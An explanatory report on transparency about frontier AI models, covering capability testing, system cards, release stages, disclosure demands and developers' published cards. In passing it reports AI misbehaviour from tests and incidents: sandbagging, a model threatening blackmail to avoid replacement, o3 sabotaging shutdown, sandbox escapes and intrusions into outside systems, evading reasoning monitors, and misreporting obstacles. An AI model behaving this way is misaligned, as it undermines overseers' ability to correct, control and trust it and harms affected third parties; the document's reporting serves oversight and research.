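# Transparency about what frontier AI models can and cannot do, and the tension with withholding releases

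## What does it mean to disclose a model's abilities, and what does it mean to withhold the model?

Transparency about frontier AI models means telling people outside an AI company what its most capable systems can do, where they fail and what dangers they pose. Release is a separate decision about who may use those systems. For several years the two mostly happened together. A company launched a model and published a document about it at about the same time, so anyone who doubted the document could try the model. Companies have since launched models without such a document, and in April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a long account of a model that the public could not use.

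### Frontier models, capabilities and tests

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI product. It takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses "frontier model" for the most capable general-purpose models. Which models qualify changes over time. The report's examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, all of which newer models have overtaken.

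Laws need a more precise threshold, and several set one by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, for example more than 10²⁶. This number is convenient because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a proxy for ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with input from more than 100 experts, notes that the number can be misleading because developers can now improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which the training count doesn't include.

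A capability is a task that a model can perform, together with how well it does so and under what conditions. A limitation is a task that the model fails at or performs unreliably. Both differ from a propensity, which is what the model tends to do in ordinary use. For example, a model may be able to write malicious software but refuse nearly every request for it.

Developers find out what a model can do by running tests called capability evaluations. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers the tests the Forum's members run in dangerous fields such as hacking and biological weapons. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises that is scored. In one of the more expensive kinds, people with little training in biology work through tasks related to engineering a pathogen. One group uses the model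 and another uses only ordinary online resources, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

The result of any such test depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out what the model can do. They can try different prompts, connect the model to software tools, give it more computing time, or run a version that developers have trained to refuse less. A model's ability is the best score it would reach under any set-up that someone could realistically arrange. Testers try only some of these set-ups, so their best score is a lower bound on the model's ability. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task, but repeated failures don't show that it can't, because a better prompt might have worked.

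The shortfall can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that on certain tasks where a model acts over many steps, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag* examines how academic papers report AI abilities, and it treats a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about only one testing configuration. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones, and it suggests that developers add a safety margin or give results an expiry date. It says testers should use enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker would achieve with the money and techniques at hand.

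A model can score below its ability because it underperforms specifically when tested, a pattern called sandbagging that Bengio and colleagues report from experiments. A score can also overstate the ability the test is meant to measure if the questions were in the training data or a multiple-choice format allows shortcuts. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do on the test itself, but that bound may not carry over to real work.

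A developer that wants to call a model harmless needs an upper bound on its abilities. Hard tests used to provide a rough one, since a model that failed easier versions of a dangerous task was unlikely to manage the real task. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that this method was becoming unreliable by early 2026. Its example is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an upper confidence bound of 60 hours. It is thus fairly easy to establish that a model can do something, but it has become hard to support a claim that it cannot, even for people with full access to the model.

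### From model cards to system cards

Test results reach outsiders mainly through a document called a system card. It developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper circulated in 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. Each trained model would come with a short document describing its intended uses, the data behind it and its performance for different groups of people. The worry at the time was that a single average score could hide poor results for some groups. One of the paper's worked examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs.

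The format then grew with the models. In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI published system cards, first for its image generator DALL·E 2 and then for GPT-4. The new name reflects that the cards cover a system, meaning one or more models together with the other parts of a product, such as a chat interface and the filters around it. In a system card today, a developer reports a model's test results, limitations, risks and safeguards, usually at launch. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations from a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, lists such reporting among its minimum practices and recommends that developers include their testing methods and the gaps in their tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages.

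Anthropic also publishes risk reports. A risk report comes out at intervals, rather than at a model's launch, and covers the risks of all of a developer's models, including unreleased ones. If a public launch is the trigger, meaning the event that starts a duty to disclose, the duty never applies to a model that isn't launched.

### Who can check a claim at each step of release

Models can be released to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels between fully closed and fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. Four levels are enough to show who can check what a developer reports: internal use, limited release, public use through the company's service, and downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. In a staged release, a developer gives more people access to a model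 or releases stronger versions of it over time.

Evaluators also differ in how much access they have to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of each word. White-box access opens up everything, including the intermediate values the model computes, and allows the evaluator to train the model further.

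At the **internal use** step, only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. The staff can check nearly anything because they have the weights, the training records and versions without safeguards. Outsiders can check a claim only if the developer invites them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw working text a model produces before its answer, and supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Government bodies in the United States and Britain have also tested models before launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists these exercises as examples of deeper access, but such access still generally depends on the developer's discretion. It can also be brief. Charnock and colleagues point out that two outside evaluators had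 less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leading companies hold internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and this difference, in ability or in time, is called the internal-public gap.

In a **limited release**, selected outside organisations run the model on their own work, so they can compare its performance with the developer's description. The contract determines what they can check. Anthropic's terms restricted partners to using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity, so they could test a claim about finding software flaws but were not permitted to test one about biology.

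**Public use through the company's service.** Anyone with an account can now try to reproduce a result or show that a supposed limitation is false. This matters because tests establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Thousands of users try far more set-ups than a test team can, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after a launch, so abilities nobody could reach on the first day may become reachable months later. But the public has only black-box access to a product with safeguards, which can hide the full extent of the model's abilities. Limits on the number of requests can also make a sample too small to prove much. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add that users often cannot see the content filters placed around the model, so they may blame the model for a failure that a filter caused.

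**Downloadable weights.** At the last step, anyone can copy the model, look inside it, retrain it, strip out its safeguards and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. The developer cannot take the weights back. In practice, the cost of chips limits how many people can do this checking. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with downloadable weights, took at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips for a compressed version of the model and $300,000 at full precision, before the cost of servers. They separate release from access because few people may be able to use a model that is available to everyone. Some claims, such as what the training data contained, still cannot be checked unless the developer publishes the data too.

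### Disclosure without access, and access without disclosure

Disclosure means giving somebody information about a model. Access means being able to run or inspect the model. A developer can provide either without the other, and there is a real case for each combination.

| | Generally released | Not generally released |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed to the public** | GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025), with a system card | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026), with a system card but only for selected partners |
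| **Not disclosed to the public** | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025), without a system card | Claude Mythos Preview in late February 2026, in use among Anthropic's staff and still without a system card |

The table simplifies the cases. OpenAI did publish benchmark scores for GPT-4.1, but not the fuller account of risks and safeguards. Mythos Preview appears twice because it moved from one cell to another when Anthropic published its card on 7 April, six weeks after staff began to use the model on 24 February. The bottom right cell is the hardest for outsiders to deal with, since they may not know that the model exists.

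Disclosure and access are more useful together. Access lets readers check a published score instead of taking it on trust, and disclosure helps a tester who sees a model fail tell whether the cause is a real limitation, a safeguard or a poor set-up. Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information about the model and the time available as separate things an evaluator needs, and argue that more of each reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar pairing to lawmakers under the motto "trust but verify", in which developers publish information and independent parties check it.

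### Who receives the information, and what it explains

A developer can disclose a model's abilities to the public, to a regulator, or to a reviewer it chooses. A system card is public, so competitors and attackers can read it too. A regulator can receive material that stays confidential. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The chosen reviewer is usually a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation, private or governmental, that tests models or checks claims about them. METR had this role in early 2026. The public then depends on the reviewer's independence and on what the reviewer may publish after any redaction (the removal of sensitive passages). METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give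 it free use of their models.

What a developer discloses matters as much as who receives it. A developer can disclose facts, such as a test score, a launch date or a list of safeguards, and its reasons for launching, delaying or restricting a model. Anthropic gave both in the Mythos Preview card. It reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. It then explained that the same skill, if widely available, could speed up attacks, and that it wanted defenders to have the model first. According to a footnote, Anthropic's safety policy had not required the restriction, and the company judged the catastrophic risks that the policy covers to be low. A reader with only the scores and the policy could not have worked out why Anthropic held the model back. Reasons are also harder to check than facts. A partner with access can test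 whether the model finds software flaws, but testing cannot show whether that ability was why the company restricted it. Outsiders can ask whether the stated reason fits the facts and whether the developer applies it to the next model.

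## Who asks for disclosure, and what would they do with it?

People who ask for information about frontier models face different decisions, so they differ in what they need to know and how soon. A bank wants to know whether a product is safe to buy, and a parent wants to know whether a child should be talking to a chatbot.

### The decisions at stake

Business customers decide whether to let an AI product into their systems. European financial firms have a legal reason to ask questions first, because EU rules on digital resilience require them to assess the risks of new technology. On this basis, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) makes eight requests of AI vendors, including adequate notice of planned AI releases, a way to switch AI functions off, and transparency about the model's architecture. Banks often get less information than they want. In a 2025 survey described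 in ProSight's *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models*, only 38% of respondents rated their vendors' technical descriptions as moderately good or better, though the survey covered all kinds of bought-in models, not just frontier AI.

The US government also asks for disclosure as a customer. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2025) instructs federal agencies to request a model, system or data card from anyone selling them a language model. Agencies should also write the memorandum's requirements into the contract so that they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a breach, which is leverage that few others who ask for disclosure have. The agencies are only checking whether a model answers truthfully and without partisan slant, and the memorandum doesn't call for tests of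 its hacking or biological weapons capabilities.

People who defend computer systems have to decide which software to repair first and how many skilled staff the work will take. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, published the essay *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*. Its main complaint is that Anthropic reported 89% agreement between the model's severity ratings and those of security contractors, but not how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. Defenders need that figure because a model that is nearly always right changes the work of every security team, while one that raises thousands of false alarms still needs experts to sort through them. The essay calls for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, independent auditing and funded access for researchers, and notes that sharing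 information does not require making the model widely available.

Legislators decide whether to write new rules and which models those rules should cover. In December 2025 four US senators wrote to eight AI companies after reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm among children. According to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), they wanted commitments to timely and consistent disclosures around model releases. By August 2026, some of the attention had moved to unreleased models. One of OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not realise its model was responsible until several days after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), Banks asked the Treasury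 Secretary what information about such models matters most to national security and public safety.

Members of Congress want explanations from the government as well. A letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) objects that the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed security concern when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Legislators can hardly judge the order without knowing the reason for it.

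Independent researchers would use disclosure to decide what to test and whether they can safely publish the result. Their best-known demand is for permission to do the research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Bommasani and colleagues explain that companies' terms of service often forbid such research, so a person who demonstrates a flaw risks losing their account or facing legal action. Researchers also need facts about other people's tests, such as how long an outside evaluator had access to a model, who paid, and what the evaluator was free to publish.

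Employees already have much of the information and must decide whether to raise a concern, and with whom. In 2024, several current and former staff of AI companies signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Bommasani and colleagues, whistleblower laws tend to protect reports of illegal conduct, but a company that launches a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. If the company has published the policy, an employee can at least cite the provision it breached.

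Investors' interest in disclosure is easier to infer than to document. They estimate what a company is worth, and they can't account for a liability if the company hides the danger behind it. Tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with US states cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. A shareholder who had seen the companies' own research on smoking might have anticipated some of that cost.

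Members of the public have the widest range of decisions to make and the least time for each. The senators' letter says that people including consumers, families and educators should be able to judge when a chatbot is appropriate, and calls system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels". Members of the public are also voters, and they live with the results of choices a company makes about hospitals and power grids without consulting them.

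### Developers know more than the people who bear the risk

Bommasani and colleagues base much of their case on unequal knowledge. Developers know the most about what their models can do and what could go wrong, but other people would suffer much of the harm. Developers also have a financial reason to hide bad news or describe it as uncertain. If all of this is true, customers and governments will make worse decisions than they need to unless developers share what they know and somebody independent checks it.

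The historical evidence comes from the tobacco and oil industries. Good studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and one from 1954 found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed doubt. When warnings on packets became law in 1966, they lobbied successfully for a single mild line. The oil industry's record is similar. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled the warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

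Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many AI developers have published safety frameworks. They add that the AI case is more pressing because people can reduce their risk of lung cancer by not smoking but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

AI differs from these industries in other ways. In both industries, independent scientists had reached the main conclusion without the companies' help, so the public lacked an honest account of the evidence more than the evidence itself. Outsiders can't study an unreleased AI model in this way, so the gap in knowledge is wider than it was for cigarettes. On the other hand, the tobacco companies understood their product's danger fairly well, while AI developers are often unsure what their models can do. Forcing them to publish everything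 they know would still leave a good deal unknown. An AI company, unlike a tobacco company, may also gain from making its product sound dangerous. Finally, we know about these cases only because the concealment came to light. They show that companies sometimes hide risks even when doing so causes enormous harm to others, but they don't show how common this is.

The analogy is therefore a stronger argument for independent checking than for publication alone. Bommasani and colleagues also draw this conclusion, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding of evidence that was already published.

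Their draft won praise from both sides of an earlier fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* quotes Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, calling the draft "brilliant", and Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the bill, calling it "solid". But the agreement has limits. In a submission on federal AI policy quoted in the same newsletter, IBM favoured light transparency and documentation requirements but opposed mandatory third-party audits, the measure that the tobacco case supports best.

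### Time to prepare, promises to check and errors to find

A second argument for disclosure is that people need time to prepare. Some abilities become dangerous once many people have them. Repairing software, training staff and passing laws take months or years, and people can only start once they know what is coming. If one developer has reached an ability, others will probably follow, so withholding a single model only delays the danger, and the delay is wasted if nobody outside the developer knows how to prepare. The Schneier on Security essay relies on this reasoning when it says there is no reason to think Mythos Preview is unique.

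Early warning gives people a chance to prepare, but the weak step in the argument is assuming that they will take it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988 that reached 5% to 10% of internet-connected machines within a day and disabled or slowed a large part of the early internet. Researchers had described the underlying weaknesses well before then. Policymakers had the warning but mostly responded to incidents one at a time, and many of the weaknesses remained after the worm.

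Another argument for disclosure is that if a developer states publicly what it will test and which results would make it hold a model back, outsiders can compare its conduct with its words, and breaking a promise does some damage to its reputation. This works only when the promise is precise. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that the model was not a "frontier" one. Critics could not show that OpenAI had broken a rule, because OpenAI decided which models counted as "frontier".

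The last argument is that outsiders find errors. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outside testers are more numerous than a company's staff, bring backgrounds the staff lack, and don't depend on the company for money. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) gives an example from May 2025. OpenAI had just opened a public page describing its safety tests when Palisade Research, an outside group, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. But Palisade could test o3 only because it was available to use, so the argument supports access at least as much as disclosure.

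### When disclosure changes behaviour

All four arguments assume that somebody acts on the information. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines when this happens under laws that force organisations to publish facts about risk or performance. It describes a cycle in which an organisation discloses a fact, users take it into account and change what they do, and the organisation notices the change and responds by improving its conduct. The cycle can break at any step. It can also be completed and still miss its purpose, for instance when shoppers read the label, switch to biscuits with less sugar and then eat more of them.

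Users act on information only if it is useful for a choice they really have, they can understand it, and its format, timing and location fit the way they already make that choice. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all three conditions. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to display a letter from A to C in the window, based on their last hygiene inspection, so diners see it when choosing where to eat. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell.

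American employers must give workers a safety sheet for each hazardous chemical they handle, a technical document that can run to several pages. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the content. Many could do little with what they did understand, because it is hard to change jobs or persuade a manager to use another chemical.

A detailed comparison of eight US disclosure policies found three highly effective: financial reporting, restaurant grades and mortgage lending disclosure. Three more worked moderately well and two failed. One of the failures required employers to give sixty days' notice of a plant closure. The notice came after the employer had decided, so workers had no chance to change the decision. This case is relevant to the argument about time to prepare. A system card published on launch day may help people adapt to a model, but it comes too late to influence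 whether the company launches it.

A long system card looks more like the chemical safety sheet than the restaurant grade. The 240-page card for Mythos Preview was of limited value to ordinary readers because they could not use the model, and so could not respond to the card by declining to buy it. They could stop buying Anthropic's other products, but the company would find it hard to tell why. They could still apply political pressure, and defenders could use the card to repair their own systems faster.

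*Full Disclosure* gives reasons to doubt that a letter grade would work instead. Simple ratings work when experts agree on the measure and most users want the same thing from it, but they tend to confuse people when knowledge is changing quickly or is in dispute. The paper's example is the American colour code for terrorist threats, which signalled that people should be alert but not what to watch for. An announcement that a model is "dangerous at hacking" has the same defect unless defenders also learn which kinds of software are at risk. The senators' comparison with nutrition labels also sets a fairly modest goal, because those labels worked only moderately well, and older and less educated shoppers had more trouble understanding them.

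### Who reads 240 pages?

One objection to disclosure is that hardly anyone uses it. The summary of *Full Disclosure* reports that across eighteen policies, the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

The mortgage case suggests that disclosures may not need a mass readership to be useful. Few loan applicants ever looked at the lending data, but community groups, economists and regulators used it to document racial discrimination and press banks to change. Their pressure worked best when a bank wanted to merge with another, because the bank then had to satisfy regulators about its lending. Specialists can do the same job for system cards. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, says the people who need the information are "people like me", a small minority trying to follow where the technology is going. A government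 contract could provide the kind of leverage that mergers gave the community groups.

Disclosure can also change the organisation that writes the document. When a law made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said they looked at the total for the first time. This reply is weaker than the one about specialists because it depends on executives caring what the report contains.

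### The penalty for candour

Another objection is that honest companies suffer for their honesty. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers built the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and resorting to manipulation, and prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair.

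News outlets ran headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". People on social media were angry about a separate test in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct, and some said they now distrusted both the model and the company. Goldman worried that other developers would see this reaction and disclose less.

Some critics thought the tests themselves were misleading. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that in the whistleblowing case the model had an email tool and an instruction to act boldly in service of its values, and produced text to match. That is a fair warning against reading intentions into the result, but it doesn't make the result useless, since customers also give models email tools and loosely worded instructions. *Full Disclosure* describes a similar confusion over factory pollution. Journalists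 treated the pounds of chemicals a factory released as a measure of its danger to health, and companies then cut total pounds when they should have cut exposure to the most toxic chemicals.

There is little evidence from 2025 that the penalty was large enough to discourage disclosure. Goldman's examples of companies holding back are GPT-4.1 and a late model card from Google, but both came before the Opus 4 coverage, so the coverage cannot have caused them. Within days, The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *The integrity behind ethical AI* also praised Anthropic for its openness. Anthropic later published a card twice as long for Mythos Preview.

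In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) responded with a letter asking the company to publish its logs and answer a list of questions by 24 August. The incident was serious, and Congress would have been failing at its job if it had ignored it. Still, a company deciding whether to volunteer such a report would notice that Anthropic's disclosure had brought more demands.

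The best remedy is probably to require all developers to disclose. Readers could then compare one company's blackmail result with results from the same test on every other leading model, and see whether it is unusual. The duty would have to cover running tests as well as publishing results. Otherwise a developer could avoid embarrassment by not running the tests, much as some factories achieved "paper reductions" in pollution by changing how they estimated it.

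### Alarm as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers that it has built something nobody else has. That is a worry in a market where buyers already distrust what they hear. In a survey reported by the trade publication CFOtech US, 78% of buyers said that many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare. AFME asks vendors to avoid "AI washing", or overselling the AI in their products.

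The Mythos announcement shows that the problem can arise without a false statement. Anthropic reported that the model turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its previous flagship model. The Schneier on Security essay calls such examples a "highlight reel", but also treats the decision to withhold the model as evidence that the company was serious. These views are compatible, because a claim can be true, worth making public and good for business. There is a separate dispute about whether Anthropic overstated this one.

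The objection supports asking for different facts. Successes chosen by the developer are nearly useless for judging how good a model is, because a weak model given enough attempts will also produce some. Readers need the number of attempts, the rate of false alarms and the cost of each success. Those figures do little to promote a model, and publishing them gives the developer's partners and auditors specific claims they can dispute.

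## How much do developers reveal about the models they release?

Anthropic and OpenAI tell the public a good deal about the models they launch, including results that make the models look bad. They say much less about how they built the models or which test results would have stopped a launch. The card Anthropic published for its newest models in November 2026 is both candid and incomplete in these ways.

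### The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on hacking and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most readers of the card can therefore test only the more restricted version.

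Anthropic measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, five points on this index roughly double the chance of success at a given task, and Mythos 5.2 gained nearly that much over the ten-week-old Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had earlier reported a single jump in its progress, but acknowledged in the model's card that its progress had become steadily faster. To test hacking ability, Anthropic gave the model 1,829 published software flaws to find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

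The biology results are more detailed. Participants used the model on demanding research tasks. In one, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also described persistent failures of judgement, such as citing barely relevant papers and overrating the novelty of small variations. It concluded that the model had not reached the second of its danger thresholds for biology. The card gives readers enough detail to see that some of this evidence is participants' opinions about what they could have done alone, which is weaker than a comparison with people who actually worked alone.

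Anthropic reported bad behaviour as well as ability. It tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the new models' output than in that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic conceded that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

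Fable's main safeguard is a set of filters that block risky requests and pass them to an older model. Anthropic said these filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing and were just as robust. Users can notice if fewer requests are blocked, but they would have to attack the filters to check their robustness. Three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before launch. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. However, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and thezvi suspects from the published details that METR could not run many tests.

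### What Anthropic left out

The largest omission is how Anthropic made Fable 5, released in June 2026. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. According to thezvi, the training section of the 5.2 card does not differ meaningfully from those in earlier cards.

A second gap is in the thresholds, the scores at which a developer would judge a model dangerous. Anthropic gave verdicts on biology and hacking, but thezvi, who agrees with the biology verdict, could not tell what higher score would have changed it. If a developer sets a threshold only after seeing the score, outsiders can't hold it to that threshold.

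Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that speed up its own AI research. In the card, the company said it believed that internal use of the model had not doubled its rate of progress. thezvi objected that the point estimate of the speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 repetitions of the calculation gave a factor of 2 or more. Anthropic could still be right, but these figures give little reason for confidence. The day after the launch, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, but someone who read only the card would have missed the second, more important one.

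### How OpenAI's card compares

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later the same month. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI, using its own scale, rated Astra Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. This was a plainer admission than Anthropic's, but the two companies define their thresholds differently, so Astra is not necessarily the more dangerous model.

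OpenAI also disclosed what had become worse. Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had also found that the new models were easier to persuade to do things they had refused, and adjusted them before launch.

OpenAI's outside testers disagreed with the company and with one another. OpenAI's own biology tests at the High level showed a slight decline since GPT-6 Astra, while the evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found mixed results. On hacking, the UK AI Security Institute placed Astra among the leading models, but the security firm Irregular saw no improvement. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. Differences in how testers elicited the model's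 abilities could produce the same pattern. OpenAI helped readers by publishing the conflicting results, though thezvi would have liked more curiosity about why some scores fell.

### Late cards and revised cards

Developers have sometimes published a model's system card or model card weeks after its release, or not at all. OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. It never published one for GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March but did not publish a model card until 16 April. That card was six pages long and contained little about dangerous capabilities, and Google published a fuller report at the end of the month. Google explained that the March version was experimental, though the public was already using it. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model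 card about six weeks later.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI generally published a system card at launch and corrected it afterwards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was dated 9 June, the day of launch, and Anthropic issued corrections on 11 June. One concerned a simulated vending-machine business, which the model had run best at "high" effort, not at the maximum as first stated. In April, Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card a day after publishing it, because the quotation had come from a different model. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more substantial. Six days after publishing the card on 3 September, OpenAI expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

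Correcting a card is better than leaving it wrong, and a dated log lets readers see what changed. But journalists and customers pay most attention in the first few days. OpenAI's summary of the safety results called GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer" than an earlier model in higher-risk scenarios. Someone who read that summary in the first week would have had to return to the full card to find the added warning.

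### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure whether the industry as a whole is becoming more open, which individual cards don't show. A team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched it in October 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other products build on, a broader category than frontier models. The team checks each company against 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the wages it pays for data work, and gives it one point for each indicator it satisfies.

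In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, ten developers averaged 37 points. The leaders scored between 47 and 54, and the lowest score was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same indicators, and the average rose to 58. The average then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, which covered 13 companies and came out in December 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford University (2025).

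Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The other twelve companies averaged about 35 without IBM. Aigazine reports that only IBM gave outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data. Disclosure also seems to depend on the type of customer. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. This may be partly because business customers can ask for this information in their contracts, but four companies are too few to prove it.

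In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and added questions about how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track their use. They also scored four companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 therefore does not mean that companies disclosed a third less. The rise between 2023 and 2024 may partly reflect a change in how the researchers collected information. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which included facts that a search would have missed. The large drops at Meta and Mistral are better evidence of a real decline than the fall in the average, because they compare each company with itself, although the indicators changed for them too.

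The index is also a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. Developers earn points for disclosures about labour, data and energy as well as risk, and a point for publishing an evaluation is weak evidence that the evaluation was good. IBM's score of 95 is an achievement, but IBM does not make the models that worry governments most.

### o3 and the missing 15 points

A developer can publish an accurate score and still give readers the wrong impression. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. No other model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days Epoch tested the public version and found that it scored about 10%.

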